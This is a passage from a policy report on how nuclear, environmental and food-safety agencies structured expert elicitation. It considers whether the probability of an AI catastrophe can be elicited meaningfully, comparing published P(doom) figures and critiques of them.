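Step 5 was the hardest in the trials. In a project on human error, the organisers asked how likely a certain condition was to lead to a failure, but several experts instead estimated how often the condition occurred. The organisers explained the difference repeatedly over two workshops, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the leader left that judgment out of the result. In a project on reactor accidents, experts understood "common cause failure", a standard term in their field, in several different ways. Training, group meetings and individual interviews didn't reveal this. It came out only when the experts presented their judgments to one another. If engineers can disagree about an established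 term, a panel on AI could easily disagree about "meaningful assistance" without noticing.

Organisers can scale the steps down but are not supposed to skip any. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, tested how small an exercise could be. They held a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop with six experts, who received only a few pages of preparation. They thought that a little extra effort had brought the benefits of a structured process. However, they asked for practical knowledge rather than numbers, and they had no budget for a reviewer to follow the work. Their exercise shows that the approach can be used with few resources, but it did not test whether such a small exercise can produce good probabilities.

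### A worked example: how often large pipes break

If a pipe breaks in a reactor's cooling system, an emergency system has to replace the lost water. US rules require that system to cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe, which engineers regard as extremely unlikely. The NRC was considering a smaller break as the basis for the requirement, so it needed to know how often breaks of each size occur. It could not work this out from operating records, because no large break had happened, or from models of crack growth alone, because the problem was too complex.

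The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, published in 2008, describes how the agency used an expert panel to estimate these frequencies. The organisers began with a pool of 55 people, approached 25 and chose 12, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience. The panel first met in February 2003.

At that meeting the experts and some of the organisers practised on questions about the number and health of older American men. They gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but the ranges did so only 82% of the time on the first question and between 61% and 72% on the other three. These experienced engineers were overconfident, as people usually are, at least on a subject outside their field.

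The organisers then broke the problem into parts. They defined a few base cases, each a particular set of pipes under stated conditions, and some panel members calculated how often these would fail. Each expert chose a base case for comparison and estimated how much more or less often other parts would fail. If the base case fails once in a million years and another set of pipes fails three times as often, that set fails three times in a million years. Analysts added up the frequencies for the parts to get each expert's total.

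The organisers used ratios because they thought people judge them better than absolute numbers. The practice questions gave weak support for this. The experts' ranges contained the true value 61% of the time when they estimated how common several illnesses were, and 71% to 72% of the time when they estimated how the rates compared between age groups.

For every quantity, each expert gave a middle value, a lower bound and an upper bound, with a 5% chance that the truth lay beyond each bound. The experts prepared their answers separately, explained them in day-long individual interviews, and could revise them after a final group discussion. The analysts then widened the ranges of experts who had been unusually confident. These are some of the results for pressurised water reactors, one of the two reactor types studied, in breaks per year at an average plant.

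| Width of break | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over ½ inch | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| Over 3 inches | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Over 31 inches | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The mean frequency for the largest break is about one in 34 million years of operation. Its 95th percentile is about 2,300 times its 5th, compared with about 33 times for the smallest break. The experts were much less certain about break sizes for which they had no cases.

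These figures also depend heavily on how the experts' estimates are combined. The analysts used the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude. For two estimates of one in a million and one in 100 million, the geometric mean is one in 10 million, but the ordinary mean is about five times higher. Switching to the ordinary mean raised some of the panel's combined estimates about thirtyfold for pressurised water reactors and a hundredfold for boiling water reactors.

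The NRC therefore declined to recommend one set of numbers for every use. When its staff considered a smaller break size for the rule, they looked at the results under all the methods. The elicitation had shown how much the results depended on the choice of method, but not which method was right.

### Better numbers or better records

For small breaks, the panel's estimates can be compared with operating experience. In boiling water reactors, the panel's mean was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, less than 20% above the observed rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. In pressurised water reactors, the panel's figure was about twice the observed rate, mostly because the experts expected more trouble from a type of corrosion cracking. The comparison is reassuring but not an independent test, because the experts knew the operating record and many of them based their estimates on it.

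The larger breaks are harder to check. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) revisited the estimates with two more decades of knowledge in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*. They reran several of the base cases with a newer computer model of cracking and got results within or below the original range. When they updated the estimates with operating experience up to mid-2024, the frequencies for breaks of about seven inches and wider fell by at least a factor of ten.

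That does not mean the panel was wrong by a factor of ten, because operators have since improved inspections, materials and water chemistry. But the panel also made forecasts, and its mean estimates for large breaks in pressurised water reactors more than doubled by the time the average plant was 40 years old. The update points in the opposite direction, which suggests that the experts foresaw the ageing of the pipes better than the benefits of these improvements. The comparison is imperfect, because Sallaberry and colleagues used the original panel's answers for the probability that a damaged pipe goes on to break, so the update may contain any error in those answers.

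None of this compares the panel with a less formal way of asking the same experts, so nobody can say how much accuracy the rules added. The NRC writes only that a higher SSHAC level "presumably" produces judgments that deserve more confidence, and it acknowledges that very few kinds of training have reduced cognitive bias. The best evidence that the rules improve accuracy is indirect and comes from the trial projects, where discussion exposed misunderstandings that would otherwise have gone into the results.

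There is more direct evidence that the rules help people trace and reuse judgments. The NRC kept each pipe expert's answers and explained how it had combined them, so readers could see how a different way of averaging would change the result, and Sallaberry and colleagues could reuse the answers for a new purpose about twenty years later.

The process has also been widely accepted. Every operating nuclear power plant in the United States now has a Level 3 earthquake study, and the NRC lists projects in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. But operators had good reason to adopt a process their regulator had already approved, whether or not it gave better answers. The NRC says that users have not yet widely adapted the process to hazards other than earthquakes.

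For premise 2, the nuclear record is strong evidence that rules can make expert judgment more systematic, but only weak evidence that they make it more accurate. It supports asking AI companies to define their questions, keep individual estimates and let outsiders follow the reasoning. It gives a regulator much less reason to assume that a company's risk estimate is correct just because the company followed those steps.

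## What environmental and food safety agencies learned from writing guidance

The effect of air pollution on a country's death rate and many food risks are much harder to estimate than the failure of a reactor's pipes, because engineers know how many pipes there are and how they usually fail. EPA wrote a discussion paper on how to get numbers from experts about these harder questions, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, wrote an operating procedure for doing so.

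### Why EPA formed a task force in 2005

EPA's early elicitations had a mixed reception. According to EPA's white paper, the agency's study of ozone in 1977–78 had no formal protocol, and many scientists were sceptical of such work. In 1979 the agency's outside advisers, the Science Advisory Board, set up a subcommittee to review its methods. In the 1980s, with the board's help, EPA ran a better-received study of how lead lowers children's IQ. EPA did not base any regulatory decision on these early studies.

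Pressure to use expert elicitation grew after 2000. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences committee urged EPA to build probability distributions, based on data and expert judgment, into its main estimates of what air pollution rules achieve. In 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called for formal uncertainty analysis of any rule with economic effects of at least $1 billion a year, and suggested elicitation as a way to fill gaps.

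EPA set up its task force in the spring of 2005. In *Challenges for Policy Makers and Practitioners*, its co-chair Robert Hetes explained that most EPA analysts and decision-makers didn't know the method, that there were no clear guidelines, and that projects already under way might set precedents. Frontier AI is in a similar position now, since the EU Code requires forecasts but doesn't specify how companies should make them.

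### When the white paper recommends asking experts

The white paper presents elicitation as one tool among several. In its tiered approach, analysts first describe the uncertainty in words, then check how much the result changes when they vary an input, and use full probability distributions only if the decision would benefit. Even a dataset with fewer than 20 measurements may support a statistical estimate, so analysts should consider one before turning to experts.

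Elicitation is most useful when scientists have a body of knowledge but don't agree on how to interpret it. There is little need for it when data are plentiful and scientists broadly agree. When experts have too little evidence to form a judgment, their numbers may look more precise than they are, so the task force suggests asking them to rank scenarios instead.

The task force estimates that an elicitation takes eight months to two years and costs $250,000 to $2 million, compared with one to four months and about $25,000 for a written peer review. It also warns that cutting the steps that control bias would remove much of the reason for choosing elicitation.

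The task force suggests that nine experts may be a convenient maximum because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that asks identical questions of more than nine people may need OMB's approval.

The paper has no official force because the task force didn't formally seek comments inside and outside the agency. EPA's web page for the draft, *Expert Elicitation White Paper* (2009), carried the same caveat. EPA asked the Science Advisory Board how useful elicitation could be, how to strengthen its scientific basis, and what using it would mean for the agency. The board delivered its advice in January 2010, but this review didn't replace formal consultation, and the final version of August 2011 still disclaimed any official status.

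The white paper also left important choices open. Hetes had argued for minimum quality standards that depended on how an agency meant to use the results. The paper lists such standards, and when to combine experts' judgments, among the issues to address in designing an elicitation, but it doesn't set any standards. The task force thought elicitations differ too much for a "cookbook" approach.

### Twelve experts on deaths from fine particles

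EPA's most ambitious elicitation concerned fine particles, specks of pollution less than 2.5 micrometres across. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetary benefits in the agency's main reviews of the Clean Air Act, so the total depended largely on the uncertain relationship between fine particle exposure and death.

EPA first ran a pilot with five experts. It had to finish within a year, so the organisers held no workshops. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the full study. The consultancy recruited eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and a physician, all nominated by their peers.

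The main question was how much annual deaths from all causes would fall among US adults if the annual average level of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. Each expert answered in an interview of about eight hours. The interviewers asked for evidence on both sides before asking for numbers, then showed the expert how many deaths a year those numbers implied. At a later workshop, the experts saw one another's anonymized answers. Four then made revisions, but only one changed any of the percentiles.

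The experts' median answers ranged from a 0.7% to a 1.6% fall in deaths. In a population with two million adult deaths a year, that would mean 14,000 to 32,000 fewer deaths each year. Ten of the twelve experts were at least 90% sure that fine particles cause early death, and the other two put the chance at 70% and 35%.

These medians are not all comparable. Seven experts assumed in their distributions that the particles cause deaths and stated their doubts separately, while five included their doubts in the distribution. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 35% chance that the effect is real, and that if it is real, deaths would fall by 1% on average. With that doubt included, the expected fall is 0.35%, but the median is zero because the expert thinks there is probably no effect. A reader who compared medians without knowing which kind they were could badly misjudge how the experts disagree.

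Industrial Economics reported the twelve experts' distributions separately rather than combining them. The organisers had chosen experts to cover the range of respectable opinion, so weighting them equally might have given a rare view too much influence and a common one too little. The Science Advisory Board's health subcommittee had also advised EPA to present every judgment and examine the reasons for disagreement before considering whether to combine them. The organisers used no seed questions, partly because they doubted they could find ones equally fair to toxicologists and epidemiologists.

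### What the reviewers could and could not judge

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) reports that six outside reviewers praised the study. Two would have liked the panel to include someone more sceptical that the particles cause deaths, and one of these two objected to using subjective judgment as the only basis for describing uncertainty. The reviewers commented most on how the study treated causation. Granger Morgan, one of the six, wasn't sure that the experts had understood the option of including their doubts in the distribution.

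The panel also included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who had led the two studies the report uses as reference points. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the panel was not an independent check on those studies.

Almost all the experts in this case gave wider ranges than the statistical margins of error in the most influential studies, because they also allowed for flaws that those margins leave out. This was mostly the opposite of the false precision that critics of elicitation in general had expected. The American Bar Association, for example, warned in 2003 that where the science is very uncertain, elicited distributions amount to guesses that look more exact than they are.

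The accuracy of the experts' answers is harder to judge because nobody knows the true effect. Eleven of the twelve experts didn't include a safe level, below which the particles do no harm, in their estimates. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) reports that scientific panels have consistently found that the particles cause early death and have supported estimates that assume no safe level. These findings favour the majority's view, although the panels drew on the same field and much of the same research. They don't show whether 0.7% or 1.6% was closer to the true effect.

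The pilot also does not show how much the better procedure helped. The experts in the full study were generally more confident and gave higher estimates than those in the pilot, but Industrial Economics attributed this mainly to new research. For premise 2, the study therefore supports much the same conclusion as the nuclear record. The formal process showed why experts disagreed and produced a fuller account of the uncertainty, but nobody has measured how much more accurate it made the estimates.

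### How the results entered the benefit estimates

EPA ran each expert's distribution through the same benefits calculation. For the 2006 air quality standards, the twelve experts' estimates ranged from 1,200 to 12,700 deaths avoided in 2020, according to the white paper. The two epidemiological studies gave 2,500 and 5,700. The experts' estimates differed about tenfold, but their medians only about twofold, presumably in part because the calculation also included doubts about causation and about a safe level. EPA labelled the experts' results so that readers wouldn't mistake them for measurements.

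Before the full study was finished, Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that EPA had included the estimates in its draft analysis of the standards but left them out of the executive summary because it considered them too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick say the elicitation's results still went into dozens of regulatory analyses in the 2000s and 2010s. The results informed the public case for the rules more than the decisions themselves, because the law often doesn't let EPA base a rule on costs and benefits.

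In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It argued that its past analyses had not described the uncertainties adequately and that single estimates had overstated how much it knew. Hubbell and Krupnick reject this, citing the elicitation and decades of published ranges, and note that EPA still publishes cost estimates with little discussion of their uncertainty. Hubbell led EPA's work on benefits and served on the elicitation task force, so he is not neutral. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that EPA has continued the practice, weakening proposed limits for waste incinerators without estimating the health benefits lost.

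About twenty years earlier, Hetes had warned that people could misuse uncertainty analysis to delay action. A regulator that publishes a wide range for an AI risk should expect some readers to treat it as a reason to ignore the risk. Elicitation guidance can't prevent that, but a rule set in advance for how decision-makers must treat a wide range would make it harder.

### EFSA's operating procedure

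EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) starts from the same problem, that evidence is often limited and unaided expert judgment is often biased. But it is a 278-page guide for people who have to run an elicitation. It covers the process from defining the problem to documenting the result and specifies who is responsible at each stage. The working group in charge of the risk assessment frames the problem, a steering group chooses the experts and the method, and an elicitation group questions the experts.

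The guidance then gives detailed instructions for three protocols, Sheffield, Cooke's and Delphi, and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each so that organisers can choose the one that fits their case. For example, Delphi suits experts who can't meet, while Cooke's model is an option only if there are good seed questions. Offering a choice also avoided a dispute that the evidence couldn't settle. The drafting group included specialists in rival methods, among them Anthony O'Hagan, according to EFSA's *Minutes of the 23rd web-meeting of the Working Group* (2014).

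EFSA also invited outside comments in *Public Consultation on the Draft Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2013) and then issued the document as its own guidance, which EPA's task force had not done.

### Which document people used

Neither agency seems to have published a count of the elicitations run under its document, so the evidence on uptake is indirect. For EPA, it suggests few new elicitations. The latest expert elicitation report on its web page *Benefits Reports for Air Pollution Regulations* dates from August 2010, a year before the white paper came out. The page covers only one part of the agency's work, but that part has the most experience with elicitation. The dozens of later analyses mostly reused the experts' answers from 2006.

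The white paper didn't settle the matter for other US agencies either. In 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services received its own paper, *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* by Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill. An appendix lists five steps for running an elicitation, but like the white paper, it states that it isn't new guidelines.

EFSA has invested more in using its guidance. Soon after publishing it, EFSA paid for a course on how to steer an elicitation, which Hart, O'Hagan and colleagues describe in *Training Course on Steering an Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. It was still commissioning courses ten years later, when Sahlin and colleagues reported on online versions. Lund University, where Sahlin works, says that elicitation is now part of EFSA's assessment processes. EFSA probably hasn't abandoned the method, since it kept paying for courses, but training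 doesn't prove frequent use, and Lund has reason to speak well of its own researcher's influence.

EFSA's staff also had a stronger reason to use the method. A 2016 draft of EFSA's guidance on uncertainty said every assessment must state the range of possible outcomes and how probable they are. It did not prescribe a method for doing this but gave expert judgment a key role. OMB's demand for formal uncertainty analysis, by contrast, applied only to the most expensive US rules. The difference in uptake may therefore depend less on how well each document was written than on how often staff had to produce a probability.

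### What could carry over to AI

For AI, this suggests that a duty to give probabilities and instructions for producing them would work best together. The EU Code already imposes part of the duty by requiring companies to forecast when a model will exceed the next risk tier. A discussion paper could help companies think about how to meet the duty. An operating procedure would also specify who chooses the experts, which protocols are acceptable and which records to keep, so an outsider could check whether a company had complied.

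Like the NRC, EPA's task force would not use elicitation where research could answer the question in time. A company can run a trial to learn whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but not to learn how attackers will adapt in the year after release, so experts' time is better spent on the second question. If a full elicitation costs as much and takes as long as EPA's do, it makes sense only for questions that will still matter after the current model is replaced.

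Organisers can also use EPA's way of handling disagreement, which is to work out which decision each expert's estimate would lead to before anyone considers an average. If every estimate leads to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter for that purpose. If some estimates would lead a company to add safeguards and others would not, someone still has to decide, but they can see the split, which an average would hide, and ask why the experts disagree.

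A panel on AI could follow EFSA's procedure exactly and still have far less evidence to work with. The fine-particle experts disagreed about how to interpret the studies they relied on, but those studies had followed large groups of people for years and compared death rates between more and less polluted places. No such data exist for catastrophes caused by AI. Unlike particles, attackers and AI developers also change their behaviour in response to new regulations.

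## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be elicited at all

Premise 3 is that experts know something relevant to the AI quantities. It is hardest to defend for the number people quote most, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, and whether one happens will depend on what companies, attackers and governments do.

### Who could know the answer

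Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate change and energy, set out conditions for them in 2014. Several match what the agencies ask for: elicitation should not be used as a cheap substitute for research, experts should answer in numbers, and interviewers should guard against bias. The topic must also be one that some people can predict. Morgan draws no sharp line between topics that meet this condition and those that don't, but doubts should grow as a question moves from matters of fact, which scientists can study with data and well-validated models, towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave.

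An event can meet this condition even if nobody has ever observed it. Morgan and colleagues asked climate scientists for the probability that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, would collapse. The scientists had never observed such a collapse, but they had ocean measurements and physical models they could check against those measurements.

AI researchers have no comparable model of a catastrophe, and they get little of the feedback that builds good judgment. According to *Expert Status and Performance*, judgment has improved with experience in fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters learn quickly and unambiguously whether they were right. AI researchers learn quickly how a model scores on a test, but not whether their views on catastrophe are sound.

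Forecasters' reasons also show how much the probability depends on how people behave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records) and the public. The forecasters disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, partly because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much in predicting that political response.

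Most of the question therefore fails Morgan's condition, but not all of it, because partial knowledge can support an upper limit on a probability without supporting a single best estimate. If an expert can show that a certain kind of attack needs a capability with at most a 10% chance of existing by 2030, the chance of a catastrophe from that kind of attack by 2030 is also at most 10%, however little the expert knows about attackers.

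### What the published numbers refer to

Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Even one person's estimate can change meaning as others repeat it. Scribner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) instead describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A disaster that killed a billion people would count under the first description but not the second.

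Other well-known estimates are no easier to compare. Scribner quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at about 20%, without a date for either. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a more precise estimate from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

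Organised studies define their outcomes more carefully. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries. The study covered 24 types of risk, from weapons to loss of privacy, and each expert rated only the types they knew about.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years, so 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. The average estimate of that chance was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody took extra precautions, and above 5% for all 24 even with practical, cost-effective precautions.

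These figures are less alarming than they look, because harm could count as "catastrophic" without mass death. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe enough damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind when they rated the same risk.

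The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold for catastrophe. Its expert panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute also puts a similar question to four leading AI models and publishes the median of their answers. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another.

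| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, mean | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 12.8% to 21.5% for each of the five most severe risks, without extra precautions |
| Institute's expert panel, median | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | 2050 | 62% |
| Institute's expert panel, median | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
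| Four AI models, median | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| Tournament's AI experts, median | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, median | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

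The Delphi panel's highest figure for 2030 is about 70 times the institute's. But the institute's question required roughly 800 times as many deaths, and a financial loss alone would not count.

The institute's experts also answered a question with a threshold closer to the Delphi panel's. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is within the Delphi panel's range for its most severe risks. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million and each Delphi figure covers only one type of risk. Even so, the two groups may disagree much less than the gap between 21.5% and 0.3% suggests.

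Comparing answers from the same panel gives a cleaner measure. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller event by 2050 and a 2% chance of the larger one, so the definition alone changed the answer by a factor of about 30. Their estimate for the larger event also rises with the date, from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100, and with the assumed speed of progress, from 1% by 2050 if AI advances slowly to 5% if it advances rapidly.

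People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 participants, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the gap is a poor measure of how much typical experts disagree, but it shows that informed people's answers to the same question can differ more than a hundredfold.

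Some of the spread also comes from who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people who had attended a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a median 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went unimpeded. That estimate comes from people interested enough to attend. The Delphi study may have a milder form of the same problem. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations the organisers could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that the volunteers may worry more than other experts.

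The answer format can also affect the estimates. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five severity levels might give each level 20, which implies a 20% chance of catastrophe. The Delphi panel didn't simply split its points evenly, since its average severity for the top risk was about 3.5 out of 5 and an even split gives 3. But the format may still have pushed the estimates up, because an even split already puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

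### A change of wording that moved the median 750,000-fold

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the organisers gave examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

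Because the follow-up changed both the examples and the format, it can't show which mattered more. People who answer in whole percentages have few ways to express a tiny chance, so many may have used 5% to mean "small". The examples of rare events may also have pulled the second answer too low, so neither figure is a reliable measure of what the public believes.

Experts are more used to probabilities, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on them, but they may be susceptible too. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' final median was 3%. The similarity could be a coincidence or a result of anchoring.

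Organisers can easily check whether the format of the question changes an expert's answer by asking each expert for both a percentage and odds. If an expert says 5% and later 1 in 10,000, the answers differ by a factor of 500, and the interviewer can ask which one the expert would defend. If a panel can't settle on answers that hold in both formats, the organisers shouldn't publish a number.

### The case that these probabilities are unfit for policy

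In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using any probability of extinction from AI in public policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction from AI. Forecasters have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

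A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model technological progress and government.

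Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can still appeal to a good record on other questions, but an ordinary record can't show whether they would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

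This is a strong objection to judging forecasters on everyday questions, but the huge number depends on the mix of questions. Suppose organisers ask only about rare events, and a forecaster gives each of 500 independent events a 1% chance. If those forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is under 1%, so 500 non-events would be good evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high. It is harder to tell whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI catastrophe. The same doubt applies to forecasts by AI models. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026, but that doesn't show that any model can forecast an event unlike those in the test.

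Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who fear catastrophe may be drawn to forecasting. Some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it safer to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict others must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high on balance.

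Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is legitimacy. A government that stops companies releasing open models, for example, should give those companies a reason they can examine, and a number without an explanation doesn't provide one. This is an objection to unexplained estimates more than to elicitation itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' opinions and report an average. They also think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful.

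### Belief and plausibility in place of one number

A single probability can't show whether an expert has weighed a lot of evidence or hardly any. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this by asking for the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence firmly supports only a 1/6 chance of rolling a star, because you know of one star among the six sides. Lohn calls this the Belief. It is lower than the 1/3 you might estimate from the three sides you have seen. Four sides could have stars, since only two are definitely blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, represents the three sides you know nothing about.

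For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is the first part plus ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
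|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts, A and B, could both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. A thinks the risk is well understood and the evidence points mostly to safety, while B has almost no evidence either way. A regulator who knew their reasons might fund more research in response to B's estimate, but would have less reason to in response to A's.

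The method has problems of its own. Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32, but if it is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042. The conversion to a probability is also open to dispute. Another common conversion rule splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would raise B's probability from 25% to about 50%.

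Lohn accepts that some combinations produce strange results, and that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". They may do it less accurately, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn's more modest, practical proposal is to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Elicitation guidance could require those two questions without adopting the mathematics of Belief and Plausibility.

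### Why refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem

The usual reply to these critics is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and would reliably prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. On expected costs alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. A company that declines to buy it is acting as though the chance is lower, whether or not anyone there has thought about the probability.

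The reply is sound but limited. A decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, and it doesn't give anyone the knowledge to say which. Governments may also decide on other grounds, such as a legal duty to protect the public. The reply does show that experts often don't need to agree on a precise figure. In this example, experts whose estimates ranged from 0.5% to 10%, a twentyfold difference, would all favour the safeguard. If the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, the choice would depend on which experts the company believed, and the company should know that before choosing.

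Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on judgments of likelihood. They argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the risk could also be high, so such policies should work in that case too. To check whether they do, someone would have to specify the range of estimates.

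A documented range is better than an undocumented one because other people can find its flaws. Readers can see that the Delphi study counted financial losses and discount its figures if they care only about deaths, which they can't do with a percentage from an interview that has no date or definition. But people sometimes repeat a number without its documentation. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of the Delphi results labelled as the likelihood of "AI-related catastrophic harm", and a reader could easily take 21.5% as the chance of mass death.

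People can also misunderstand one another when they state probabilities as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a 15% chance of doom as evidence of optimism. They would have called someone an optimist only if the estimate were about a thousandth of that.

### When guidance should advise against asking

A rule on when not to elicit could draw much of its content from existing guidance. EPA's task force suggests ranking scenarios when experts have too little evidence for numbers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about quantities that an expert might observe directly. An AI expert might observe how often a model completes a hacking task, but not the yearly rate of AI catastrophes.

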